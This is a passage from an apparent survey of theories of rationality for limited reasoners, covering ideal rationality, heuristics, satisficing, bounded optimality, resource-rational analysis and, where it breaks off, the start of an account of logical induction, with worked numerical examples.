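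This reply defeats the argument, but it makes the ideal a poor source of advice. Suppose someone has proved a fairly complex theorem and checked the proof several times. Christensen thinks she should still not bet her house against a nickel that the proof is correct, because she knows that people make mistakes. Smithies agrees that she should refuse the bet by ordinary standards, but holds that ideal standards require her to accept it. Someone who kept accepting such bets would eventually lose her house, because one of her proofs would contain a mistake.

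The reply also doesn't address Cherniak's complaint that some inferences are easy but worthless. No distinction between senses of "can" or "ought" explains why concluding "it is raining and it is raining" would bring anyone closer to perfection.

### The top of the scale

The ideal may still have a use even if nobody can reach it and nobody should try to follow it directly. We constantly call people more or less rational, and on one view these comparisons presuppose something that would be perfectly rational.

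Carr illustrates this answer with a library example. Kerry ought to return her books by six o'clock. But it is twenty to six and she is an hour away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements can be true because they rest on the same library rules and differ only in which facts we hold fixed. Carr proposes that ideal and ordinary standards of rationality are related in the same way. Both rank a reasoner's possible states on the same scale. The ideal "ought" picks out the best state, and the ordinary "ought" picks out the best state compatible with the human limitations we hold fixed. As we hold fewer limitations fixed, the ordinary standard becomes more demanding, and when we hold none fixed it coincides with the ideal.

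Carr also considers the economist Amartya Sen's objection to ideal theories of justice, that we can compare two options without knowing which option is ideal. A hiker can see which of two mountains is taller without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. Comparisons may not even require that a best option exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that there might be better and better reasoners without a best one, just as there may be no fastest possible marathon runner.

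Deductive closure sets a maximum, since a reasoner who believes every consequence of its beliefs has none left to add, but it gives us no way to rank reasoners who fall short. Suppose that one man infers that the dam will break and then stops thinking, while another draws a million conclusions of the form "it is raining and it is raining". Both have missed infinitely many consequences, so we can't rank them by how many they missed. If we count the conclusions they have drawn, the second man is far ahead, although the first is plainly the better reasoner. To rank them correctly, we need a way to judge which conclusions are worth having, and deductive closure doesn't provide one.

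Carr accepts that the ideal rules define only perfect rationality, and argues that convention settles much of the rest. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770 that every whole number is the sum of four squares. If someone inferred this theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, the inference would be valid, so nothing would be wrong with it by ideal standards, but we would ordinarily dismiss it as a lucky guess. Carr explains that people need to be able to trust one another's conclusions, and can do so only if they share a small set of rules that they can all follow. Many different sets would work, and ours does not include the direct inference to Lagrange's theorem.

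Carr takes this as a reason to study the ideal, because only the ideal is independent of conventions that could have been different. But the same argument also supports much of Sen's point, because if the ideal does not determine which of two imperfect reasoners is better, then most of our comparisons do not rest on it.

### Whether getting closer helps

Staffel (2018), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, argues that imperfect reasoners can benefit from moving towards the ideal, which would make the ideal matter more to them. As Jackson's *Settling the Unsettled* explains, Staffel distinguishes winner-take-all goods, such as a dream job, where the second-best candidate gets nothing, from goods that benefit a person more the closer she comes to the ideal. Staffel argues that rational degrees of belief are of the second kind, because less irrational ones are generally more accurate and better guides to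 action.

The argument relies on a mathematical result that Konek summarises in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*. If a person's degrees of belief violate the probability axioms, there is some way of nudging them towards obeying the axioms that is guaranteed to make them more accurate and to reduce the losses a bookmaker can force on her.

An example is the woman who believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.6 that it will not. We can measure her inaccuracy by squaring the distance of each degree of belief from the truth (1 for the true sentence, 0 for the false one) and adding the results. The table also gives the amount a bookmaker is sure to win by selling her a $1 ticket on each sentence.

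| Belief in rain | Belief in no rain | Sure loss | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 20 cents | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 10 cents | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | none | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Moving from the first row to the second helps her whatever the weather, even though she still violates the axioms. She can therefore benefit from moving closer to an ideal without reaching it.

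The last row shows why the guarantee covers only some nudges. The woman could obey the axioms by lowering only her belief that it will stay dry. The bookmaker could then no longer force a loss on her, but she would be less accurate than before if it did stay dry. But if a reliable forecast gives a 60 per cent chance of rain, she should hold exactly the beliefs in the last row. The guaranteed improvement would move her belief in rain away from the forecast, because the guarantee is based only on the probability axioms and not on her evidence. *Unsettled Thoughts* has a separate chapter on approximating an ideal that consists of several norms. Konek argues that Staffel's strategy needs a small change even where coherence is the only concern.

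The benefit is weaker for all-or-nothing beliefs. If a person's beliefs contain three contradictions with no belief in common, at least three of her beliefs are false. If she resolves one contradiction by giving up a belief, the minimum number of false beliefs falls to two, but she might give up a true belief and keep the false one. Moving towards closure does not guarantee any gain in accuracy. If the man below the dam is wrong to think that rain will break it, the obvious inference may make him less accurate by giving him a second false belief.

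Even when it is clear what an ideal reasoner would believe, the beliefs closest to hers are not always the most reasonable for a person to hold. Smithies imagines a list of fifty logical truths and fifty logical falsehoods, all so complicated that a person can do no better than chance at telling them apart. An ideal reasoner would believe the truths and reject the falsehoods. A person who did the same by guessing would match the ideal exactly, but she should have stayed undecided about all hundred. Smithies concludes that a person approaches the ideal by reasoning better, not by matching the ideal reasoner's beliefs.

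The same thing happens with actions. Smithies discusses Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has suffered a humiliating defeat. Ideally he would shake his opponent's hand, but he is so angry that he might hit him with the racquet if he went near. The best thing he can do is leave the court at once, even though this does not resemble the ideal action. According to what economists call the theory of the second best, when one feature of the best option is unattainable, the best remaining option may lack its other features too.

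### Logic as one obligation among several

De Benedetto and Marra (2024), in *Logical norms as defeasible obligations*, try to keep both the demands of logic and the principle that "ought" implies "can". Philosophers have usually tried to reconcile them by weakening the demands, for instance by saying that a person has a reason to believe a consequence of her beliefs if she is considering it. De Benedetto and Marra object that this builds facts about attention into what should be a norm of logic. "I am in my office" implies "I am in my office or all penguins are robots" whether or not anyone is considering it.

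They propose instead that a reasoner has several independent obligations. One is to draw the sound inferences from her beliefs. Others are to save time, effort, attention and memory, and to avoid overturning her most central beliefs. Each is a prima facie obligation, the moral philosopher W. D. Ross's term for one she ought to meet unless a weightier one overrides it. What she ought to do all things considered depends on how they balance. The obligation to save effort overrides the obligation to infer the sentence about penguins, but does not cancel it. The principle that "ought" implies "can" then applies only to what she ought to do all things considered, which in practice comes close to Cherniak's pragmatic rationality.

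This explains why we may criticise someone for missing an easy consequence and excuse her for missing a hard one, without supposing that logic has changed. But it is not obvious that an overridden obligation remains in the trivial cases. Someone who breaks a promise in order to save a life still owes an apology, whereas a woman who never infers the sentence about penguins owes nothing to anyone and has nothing to regret. If the obligation exists, she violates infinitely many like it at every moment, and none of these violations should affect how we judge her.

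De Benedetto and Marra's treatment of the preface paradox is also doubtful. An author believes each sentence in her book but also, reasonably, that the book contains a mistake somewhere, so her beliefs are inconsistent. De Benedetto and Marra say that she may keep these beliefs if the book has a thousand sentences, because holding them all together would exceed her attention, but that she ought to believe the conjunction if there are only three easy sentences. But limited attention does not seem to be the reason for her doubt. She can easily consider the short sentence "everything in this book is true", and she doubts it because she knows that long books usually contain errors. A reasoner with unlimited attention and the same evidence would doubt it too. De Benedetto and Marra acknowledge that other philosophers treat the paradox as a question of evidence.

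De Benedetto and Marra also do not give an exact procedure for weighing the obligations against one another. They leave that to other theories, and do not assume that every conflict has a solution. Without such a procedure, the man below the dam with a minute to spare still does not know whether to think about the roads or the boats.

### What an ideal adviser would say

Karlan (2021), in *Reasoning with heuristics*, makes the ideal relevant to limited reasoners in a different way. Heuristics are shortcuts that ignore some of the evidence or replace a hard question with an easier one. Someone using the heuristic Take the Best compares two options by looking for a single good reason to prefer one, and ignores everything else after finding it. For example, a person who wants to know which of two cities is larger might ask whether either is a capital, and stop there if only one is. Karlan reports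 that Take the Best predicted facts about cities more accurately than six competing methods.

An ideal reasoner would use all the evidence. But we can only make clumsy attempts at the ideal reasoner's methods, and Karlan argues that these attempts often produce less accurate beliefs than a good heuristic does. Karlan then imagines an adviser who reasons perfectly, knows our limitations and wants our beliefs to be accurate. She would often tell us to use heuristics, and she would not tell us to imitate her.

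Karlan says that when we follow this advice we reach a "local rational maximum", meaning that we do as well as creatures like us can, though an ideal reasoner could do better. He regards this as an achievement and not merely an excuse. A host who cannot tell petrol from gin may have an excuse for serving petrol, but he has not achieved anything. People who use a good heuristic do achieve something, because they get accurate answers. Their results come close to the ideal reasoner's, though their methods may be very different.

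The success of heuristics depends on the environment. A shortcut that works for familiar cities may fail for unfamiliar ones, while a valid inference from true premises always leads to a true conclusion. Karlan takes this as a reason to keep the ideal rules as the standard and to reject calls for a new theory of rationality. But the argument for heuristics rests only on accuracy. An adviser can compare the methods we could use by how often they give us true beliefs, without asking how closely we approach deductive closure, so someone who rejected closure as a norm could give the same advice.

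### Frictionless planes and phlogiston

Defenders of ideal rationality sometimes compare their theory to the frictionless plane that physicists often begin with. A block on a frictionless slope of 30 degrees accelerates at 4.9 metres per second squared. With a coefficient of friction of 0.1, it accelerates at about 4.05, and with a coefficient of 0.01, at about 4.82. As friction decreases, real slopes behave more like the ideal one, and a physicist who wants a more accurate answer can put friction back into the equation.

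The comparison can support either side, because a theorist can idealise in two senses. A descriptive idealisation is a convenient falsehood, such as treating a population of animals as a continuous quantity. A normative ideal is a description of perfection. Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, argues that many so-called norms of rationality are convenient falsehoods, like the physicist's assumption that fluids are incompressible. On that view, assuming logical omniscience simplifies the theory but gives no guidance on how to reason. Smithies and Carr insist that logical omniscience truly describes perfect rationality, but they then lose part of the support that physics seemed to offer. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, physicists improve an idealised model by adding realistic details, whereas philosophers who treat consistency as the final standard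 do not think such details would improve theirs.

Hooker distinguishes reversible simplifications from those that destroy essential structure. This suggests testing whether a limited reasoner comes to resemble the ideal one as we give it more and more time and memory. In some respects it does. A long enough search through all possible proofs will reach any given consequence of the reasoner's first-order beliefs, so missing any one consequence is a matter of degree, like friction. If the reasoner can speak only of the rain and the dam, it can list all eight consequences and match the ideal completely.

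With a richer language, however, one difference never shrinks, because a reasoner with finite time always has more questions than it can pursue. Extra time changes which questions it can pursue, but it still has to choose among them, and Hooker is right that the ideal theory leaves this choice out.

A theory can leave something out completely and still be worth keeping, so ideal rationality need not be like phlogiston. The ideal gas law ignores the attraction between molecules, so it cannot explain why steam condenses into water. Physicists keep the law because it is accurate for thin, hot gases and because adding attraction and molecular size to it gives better equations. Chemists could not correct phlogiston theory in this way and had to abandon it to explain burning.

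The choice between the two comparisons depends on whether a good theory of limited reasoning has to start from the ideal. Such a theory might start from deductive closure and add limits on time and memory, with its recommendations approaching closure as those limits were relaxed. In that case Cherniak would be wrong to prefer the comparison with phlogiston. But theorists might instead be able to explain how to choose questions, when to stop and which shortcuts to trust in terms of only accuracy, usefulness and the resources used. They would still need logic to determine what follows from what, but not the claim that perfect reasoners believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Karlan's adviser already gives advice without that claim, and bounded optimality, the standard met by the best program a given machine can run, is an attempt to do without it for reasoning in general.

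## The view that rationality is the best use of limited resources

Some economists, psychologists and computer scientists define rationality by the kind of comparison between methods that Karlan's adviser makes. They hold that a reasoner is rational if it reasons in the way that gets the best results with the time and memory it has, and that closure and consistency matter only when they improve those results.

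### Satisficing and type II rationality

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that it can be rational to set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it, rather than look for the best one. He called this satisficing. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) gives the example of a traveller who needs a hotel room for a conference. She wants a room for less than $150, within five miles, in a hotel with at least three stars and breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets these conditions, even if the next room on the list is better and cheaper.

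Satisficing can be the best policy when searching uses up resources. Suppose the rooms are worth anything from $0 to $100 to her, with every value equally likely, and looking at each one takes $2 worth of her time. Once she has found a room worth $80, the next room has a one in five chance of being better, by $10 on average if it is. Another look gains her $2 on average and costs her $2, so $80 is the right aspiration level. With a lower level she would stop too soon, and with a higher one she would spend more on the extra searching than she gained from it.

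This calculation finds the best aspiration level for someone who satisfices, but it does not compare satisficing with other ways of choosing. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) make a similar complaint about Simon's work, which they think describes many real decision-makers well but provides no general standard.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a more general standard in 1971. Good's type I rationality is the ordinary ideal of choosing the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Type II rationality is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Good applied the idea to chess programs, which choose a move by examining positions that could arise later in the game but don't have time to examine them all. Russell and Subramanian interpret type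 II rationality as requiring the program to examine whichever positions lead it to the best move it could find in the time available. But working out which positions those are may take more computation than the search itself.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian avoid this difficulty by evaluating whole programs instead of single decisions. The value of a program, *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), is the expected utility of what happens when machine *M* runs program *l* in a set of environments *E*, each with its own probability. Time affects the value because the environment keeps changing while the program computes. If *L*(*M*) is the set of programs that the machine can run, the bounded-optimal program is

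*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), over all *l* in *L*(*M*)

where "argmax" picks out the program with the highest value.

A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold any of 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play chess at all, but at least one scores best on average against a given population of grandmasters under tournament rules. That program is bounded optimal even if it sometimes makes a bad move. A program that searched every line of play to the end would find perfect moves, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.

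In one sense, bounded optimality starts from an ideal and adds limits to it. Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent by the same formula as a boundedly optimal one, except that the maximum ranges over every possible way of responding to what the agent observes, including ways that no program could carry out in time. That ideal concerns successful action, not deductive closure. The formula does not refer to beliefs, so a program without any could satisfy it.

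The formula also ranks imperfect reasoners, which deductive closure cannot do. Of two programs, the one with the higher value is better, even if neither is the best possible. This gives a reason to criticise the man below the dam who is convinced that thinking is useless. Cherniak measures usefulness by the agent's own beliefs, whereas *V* depends on what actually happens, and a program that never deliberates does badly wherever deliberation would have saved the agent's life. However, someone has to decide what counts as a good result. The designer does this for a machine, but a person has no designer, so the theorist must choose between the person's desires, the person's welfare and some other standard.

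Limits can also change which behaviour is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Unlimited reasoners who know how many rounds they will play betray each other in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1985 theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that a largely cooperative equilibrium exists between players with limited memory, if the number of internal states available to each is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

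### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that sorts letters by postcode. When a letter arrives, a program tries to read the code, and the machine drops the letter into a bin. The program does not know when the next letter will arrive, but as soon as one does, the machine must act on the program's best answer so far. The reward is 1 for a letter in the right bin, 0 for a letter in the wrong bin, and an amount set by the designer for rejecting a letter.

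The program runs one or more reading procedures in a fixed order. Each procedure has a running time and a quality, which is the average reward for acting on its answer. If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If the deadline is uncertain, a quick procedure may be worth running first, in case the deadline comes early. In Russell and Subramanian's example, procedure A takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, B takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds.

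| Program | Calculation | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| B alone | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C alone | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| A, then B | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A, then C | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |

C gives the best answers but finishes in time only three times in ten, so B is the better choice. Running A first helps when the deadline comes early, but it delays B, and with these numbers the two effects cancel.

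When more procedures are available, a sequence of them can do better than any single one. Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter with 40 neural networks, which took from 1 to 40 seconds to run. They assumed a network that runs for *t* seconds reads the code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9*t*), which is 59 per cent for a one-second network, 93 per cent for a three-second one and 99 per cent for a five-second one. The best sequence and the best single network both earned the most per second when about six letters arrived each minute. At that rate, the sequence earned about 7 per cent more than the single network on the same hardware.

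They also tried two rules of thumb. Choosing the network that would finish in time for half of the letters worked well when letters came in quick succession, but did far worse than the best single network when letters averaged more than five seconds apart. Choosing the network that would finish in time for 90 per cent of letters did poorly when letters came quickly. The advantage of the sequence grew as arrival times became less predictable. This suggests that a limited agent in an unpredictable world should have quick, rough answers available as well as slow, careful ones.

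### Asymptotic bounded optimality

A small change in a machine's speed or memory can change which program is best for it. Complexity theorists avoid a similar problem by ignoring constant factors in running time, and Russell and Subramanian do the same. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every rival program *l*′ and every level of complexity *n* above *n*₀,

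*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*, *E*) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*, *E*)

Here *kM* is the same machine made *k* times as fast, and *V*\* is the program's value in the worst environment of complexity *n*. So the program would need only a faster machine to match every rival.

This definition allows a single program to handle any deadline. The program first runs whatever is best for a deadline of one second, then whatever is best for two seconds, then four, then eight, and keeps the best answer so far. Suppose a rival program answers after *t* seconds. The first deadline in the series that is at least *t* is less than 2*t*, and the deadlines up to and including it total less than 4*t*. On a machine four times as fast, the program will therefore have an answer at least as good by the time the rival answers.

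A person can't buy a faster brain the way a designer can buy a faster machine. If her way of reasoning, on a brain four times as fast, would do as well as any other way would on her actual brain, she has reason to think it broadly sensible. But she may not be doing the best she can with the brain she has, and the definition allows the speed factor *k* to be much larger than four.

### Resource-rational analysis

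Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to human psychology. They assume that the brain has a limited set of elementary operations, each of which takes time, and ask which of the heuristics it can carry out is best for a given situation. The best one maximises the expected utility of the result minus the expected cost of the thinking:

*h*ₒₚₜ = argmax ( E[*u*(result)] − E[cost] ), over all heuristics *h* that the brain can carry out

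The cost includes the other uses that the person could have made of her time and attention.

Suppose a postal clerk is reading a smudged postcode, and her chance of reading it correctly improves with time in the same way as the networks' accuracy. A correct reading is worth 1, and each second she takes subtracts 0.05 because other letters are waiting.

| Seconds of thought | Chance of being right | Cost | Net value |
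|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.593 | 0.05 | 0.543 |
| 2 | 0.835 | 0.10 | 0.735 |
| 3 | 0.933 | 0.15 | 0.783 |
| 4 | 0.973 | 0.20 | 0.773 |
| 5 | 0.989 | 0.25 | 0.739 |

The clerk should stop after three seconds, because a fourth would add 0.04 to her chance of being right but carry a time penalty of 0.05. If she can stop at any moment, the best time is after about 3.2 seconds, when the rate of improvement, 0.9e^(−0.9*t*), has fallen to the penalty per second. If the penalty were only 0.01 per second, she should go on for five seconds. When she stops after three seconds, she misreads about one postcode in fifteen, but by this standard those mistakes do not make her irrational.

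Lieder and Griffiths describe resource rationality as a method for generating hypotheses about the mind, not as a new norm for judging people, though they also say that bounded optimality provides a realistic normative standard. A psychologist can use the method without believing that people are optimal, but needs the stronger claim to conclude that a particular mistake was rational. People sometimes depart from the optimum. In research that Lieder and Griffiths report, participants earned points for correct answers on tasks such as judging whether more dots were moving left or right, and set their own pace. They gathered more evidence before answering than would have earned them the most points per second.

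### How people weigh new evidence

Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, use the approach to explain why people change their minds too little. The ideal rule for revising beliefs, Bayes' rule, multiplies a person's earlier probability for each hypothesis by the likelihood, which is how probable the new evidence is if that hypothesis is true. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Zhu and colleagues assume that a limited reasoner wants to get close to the Bayesian answer but pays a cost for moving away from her earlier belief. They measure both distances by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and multiply the second by a price λ. The sum of the two is smallest when

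new belief ∝ earlier belief × likelihood^(1/(1+λ))

If λ is zero, this is Bayes' rule. As λ rises, the evidence counts for less, but the earlier belief keeps its full weight.

Psychologists have tested how people revise beliefs with two bags of poker chips, one mostly red and the other mostly blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random, draws chips from it, and after each draw asks participants how likely it is to be the mostly red bag. Bayes' rule gives a weight of 1 to both the evidence and the earlier belief. Zhu and colleagues combined results from earlier papers and found average weights of 0.47 on the evidence and 0.90 on the earlier belief. If 70 per cent of the chips in the mostly red bag are red and 30 per cent of those in the other, a first red chip should raise the probability of the mostly red bag from 50 to 70 per cent. With a weight of 0.47 on the evidence, the probability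 rises only to about 60 per cent. In a second analysis, of 127 observations from four papers, the weights were 0.33 on the evidence and 0.95 on the earlier belief.

The low weight on evidence fits the theory, but so would any weight between 0 and 1, given the right choice of λ. The theory makes a more specific prediction about the earlier belief, which should have a weight of exactly 1. The second analysis is compatible with this, but the first is not, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.88 to 0.91. Other explanations are also possible, such as that participants misjudge the likelihoods. Zhu and colleagues intend the formula to describe the results of many approximate methods that take less computation, although the formula itself takes more arithmetic than Bayes' rule because it raises the likelihood to a power. Zhu and Griffiths develop the connection with such methods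 in a later article, *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2025).

### The regress

If the clerk had to work out when to stop reading each postcode, that would take time too, and she would have to decide how long to spend on it. Thorstad illustrates the problem with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. They can choose an amount straight away, or first choose a way of deliberating about it. But they could also deliberate about how to choose that way of deliberating, and so on. If they had to make the best choice at each level before moving down to the next, they would never get as far as choosing an amount.

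Cherniak answers that unconscious mechanisms that do not reason do most of the choosing. Russell and Subramanian have the designer do the optimising. The mail sorter does not consider which network to run first, because the designer has already set the order. Lieder and Griffiths similarly say that natural selection, childhood development and learning have already solved most of the problem for us. The clerk may have picked up the habit of stopping after about three seconds without ever weighing the advantages and disadvantages.

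All three answers stop the regress by allowing a reasoner to have a good procedure without having reasoned its way to it. But they don't explain how anyone could know that the procedure is the best. A designer also has limited time and must eventually stop comparing programs, and the definition of bounded optimality doesn't specify when.

### Whether anyone can find the optimum

A bounded-optimal program always exists if the machine can run only finitely many programs, but finding it may be very hard. Even for the mail sorter, a designer who has put 40 networks in order of quality still has 2⁴⁰ possible sequences to consider, or about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian give a method that builds the best sequence out of shorter ones in a number of steps proportional to *n*²*L*, where *n* is the number of networks and *L* is their total running time. For 40 networks this is roughly a million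 steps. But *L* can be exponentially larger than the number of digits needed to write it, so the method does not run in polynomial time. They also cite John Binder's proof that any method limited to checking the deadline's probability at one moment after another will sometimes need exponentially many checks. A polynomial-time method can still get as close to the optimum as the designer likes.

The set of possible human minds is far larger, and it is less clear that natural selection could have searched it. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that appealing to evolution moves the intractability to another level without removing it. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* makes a similar argument about the view that we rely on a set of evolved heuristics, concluding that a process of adaptation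 that guaranteed even minimally rational results would need astronomical computational resources.

These arguments are about what adaptation can guarantee. Natural selection could have given us good heuristics for our ancestors' environments even if it doesn't guarantee them. But without such a guarantee, psychologists can't infer that a heuristic is optimal from the fact that it evolved. Lieder and Griffiths partly concede this, since they do not expect human heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational.

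A defender might say that people merely behave as if they had worked out the optimum. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford compare this with birds, which fly without knowing any aerodynamics. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (2014), van Rooij, Wright and colleagues reply that the comparison does not help. Many of the functions that psychologists derive when they explain behaviour as optimal are NP-hard, which means at least as hard to compute as every problem in NP. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method computes such a function for every input. Anyone who behaved exactly as if she had computed it would have to produce the same outputs, and no known physical process could do so efficiently. Van Rooij and colleagues consider five meanings of "as if", including approximation and calculation in advance by evolution, and conclude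 that none avoids the problem.

Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, shows that optimal choice can be intractable even with very few options. Suppose a regulator who knows exactly how a safety test works must decide whether to approve a drug. She has to calculate how probable the test result would be if the drug were safe and if it were not. Liu proves that no polynomial-time method finds the best action for every such test and every result, unless one action is best whatever the facts are. The proof assumes only that P differs from PP, a class that includes the problem of deciding whether more than half of all truth assignments satisfy a formula. Liu constructs a test with two possible results, one of which the regulator can interpret correctly only by solving such a problem. Finding an approximately optimal action is also intractable if the guarantee must hold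 for every result and be better than what she could achieve by ignoring the test.

Bounded optimality still works as a definition despite these objections, because it allows a program to misread the hardest signals. It is less useful as advice, because a person may be unable to find out which way of reasoning is best for her. Its supporters can answer as Smithies does in defending logical omniscience, by separating what is best from what we can fairly blame someone for not doing. But their standard was supposed to be better than the ideal because a limited reasoner could meet it, and this answer weakens that advantage.

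### Thorstad's two paradoxes

Thorstad describes two paradoxes of bounded rationality, the regress and the problem of rational irrationality. In an example of the second, the traveller rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and later books a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range. Her method was sensible, but the booking looks irrational, and she would probably change her mind if she saw the two rooms side by side. The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921, writing that when deliberation would use too many resources, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational".

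Simon's solution was to call behaviour rational whenever it results from appropriate deliberation, which makes the booking rational after all. Thorstad objects that this hides mistakes. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5. They may have been right to trust a quick method, since checking every easy sum would waste time, but the method was wrong for this problem, and their answer was wrong too. If each step inherits its status from the one before, we cannot say that they were right to trust the method but that the method and the answer were wrong.

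Another solution is to require only satisfactory actions. Thorstad takes an example from the philosopher Michael Slote, in which a woman sells her house for a satisfactory price although she could get more without delay, risk or effort. This requirement permits the sale, but Thorstad sees no good reason for her to turn down the extra money, which she could at least give to charity.

Thorstad's own solution is to assess actions, ways of deliberating and ways of choosing how to deliberate separately, judging whether each is the best of its kind. The traveller's booking was irrational because another room had higher expected utility. Her satisficing was rational if no other method had higher expected utility once the time and effort of thinking are included. These judgements do not conflict, because the time and effort affect the value of a method but not the value of a room. This also answers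 the regress, because a person faces a problem only at the levels where she has real options, usually the first few, and each problem has its own solution whether or not she has solved the ones above it.

It is less clear how to calculate the expected utility of an action when the uncertainty is about logic or mathematics. Suppose someone offers a woman a bet that costs $20 and pays $100 if the billionth decimal digit of pi is 7. She cannot work out the digit and gives each possibility a probability of one in ten, so she values the bet at $10 and refuses it. An ideal reasoner would know the digit. If we use the ideal reasoner's probabilities, her refusal is irrational whenever the digit is 7, and we are again judging actions by the standard of logical omniscience. If we use her own probabilities, her limitations already affect the standard for actions, and the levels are less separate than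 they seemed. Thorstad leaves open how level separation fits with theories that define rationality as coherence.

### Best available, good enough, and all that is feasible

Thorstad lists Cherniak among those who weaken the standards of rationality, but notes that Cherniak's main aim was to say when we can describe a creature in terms of its beliefs. The woman selling her house may stop without asking for more only under a standard of "good enough". Cherniak's norm of pragmatic rationality does not permit this if she has any use for the money, because the conclusion that she should ask for more is then both feasible and useful, and the norm requires her to draw it.

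Cherniak's norm can even be stricter than bounded optimality. The mathematician who overlooked *q* violates it, but the best program for a brain like hers might sometimes miss such an easy step, because checking every new result against everything she remembers would take more time than it saved. She violates bounded optimality only if a different way of searching her memory would have served her better overall.

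This view also gives an answer where Cherniak's norm does not. If the man below the dam must choose between thinking about the roads, which would raise his chance of escape by 30 percentage points, and thinking about the boats, which would raise it by 20, a program that starts with the roads is better, other things being equal. The standard of "all feasible and useful inferences" requires him to think about both, while the "good enough" standard allows either if a 20-point improvement is enough.

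The answer depends, however, on what we count as part of the machine. If we hold all of the man's habits fixed, the only program he can run is the one he does run, so it is trivially the best. If we hold fixed only the speed and size of his brain, the best program may be one that no human could learn, in which case everyone is irrational. Lieder and Griffiths choose something in between, the set of biologically feasible minds. They treat its limits as constant for the analysis, although they acknowledge that development and exhaustion can change them. Bounded optimality therefore needs Carr's distinction between limitations that excuse and those that do not before its formula can give any result.

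## Logical induction: not being exploitable by any polynomial-time trader

The woman who refused a bet on the billionth digit of pi gave each possible digit a probability of one in ten. Bounded optimality evaluates her way of reasoning by its results and provides no separate standard for her probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes one, and calls her state logical uncertainty. She could remove this uncertainty by thinking alone, unlike uncertainty about the weather.

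The probability calculus does not allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires logical omniscience. But no program could compute coherent probabilities, meaning ones that obey the calculus, for all of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) considers probabilities that equal 1 for every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and that add up correctly for sentences that exclude each other. If a program could compute them, one could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and keep either the sentence or its denial, always choosing one that has a positive probability together with those already kept. This would produce a computable list that settles every arithmetical question without contradiction, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. The best a program can do is keep revising its answers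 so that they approach coherent probabilities in the limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow a reasoner's probabilities to be incoherent on any given day, and judge how those probabilities change over time. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on open problems, presents their criterion as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

### Prices, proofs and worlds

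Suppose the reasoner keeps a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. On day *n* it fills in the *n*th column, giving each sentence φ a probability *P*ₙ(φ). The spreadsheet contains only what the reasoner has worked out so far, not everything it could work out. For example, most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count if the sum has fourteen ones. A program must be able to compute the probabilities, but the definition sets no limit on how long each day's computation takes.

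The probability a reasoner gives φ is also the price of a share in φ, which is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives φ a probability of 75 per cent must buy or sell any number of shares for 75 cents each.

Garrabrant and colleagues determine who wins these bets using a deductive process, a program that publishes a finite list *D*ₙ of proved sentences on each day *n*. Each list contains everything on the earlier lists. For example, *D*ₙ might consist of every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

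Some sentences will never appear on the list, and neither will their denials, so the definition needs a way to value shares in them. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence in a way that respects the meanings of "and", "or", "not" and "if". A world is still open on day *n* if it makes every sentence in *D*ₙ true. Early on, an open world may make false arithmetical claims true, such as "7 is not prime", because the deductive process has not yet ruled them out.

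Suppose a trader has bought ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. The profit in a given world depends on which of φ and ψ are true there.

| World | Value of the shares | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both φ and ψ true | $20 | $15 |
| Only φ true | $10 | $5 |
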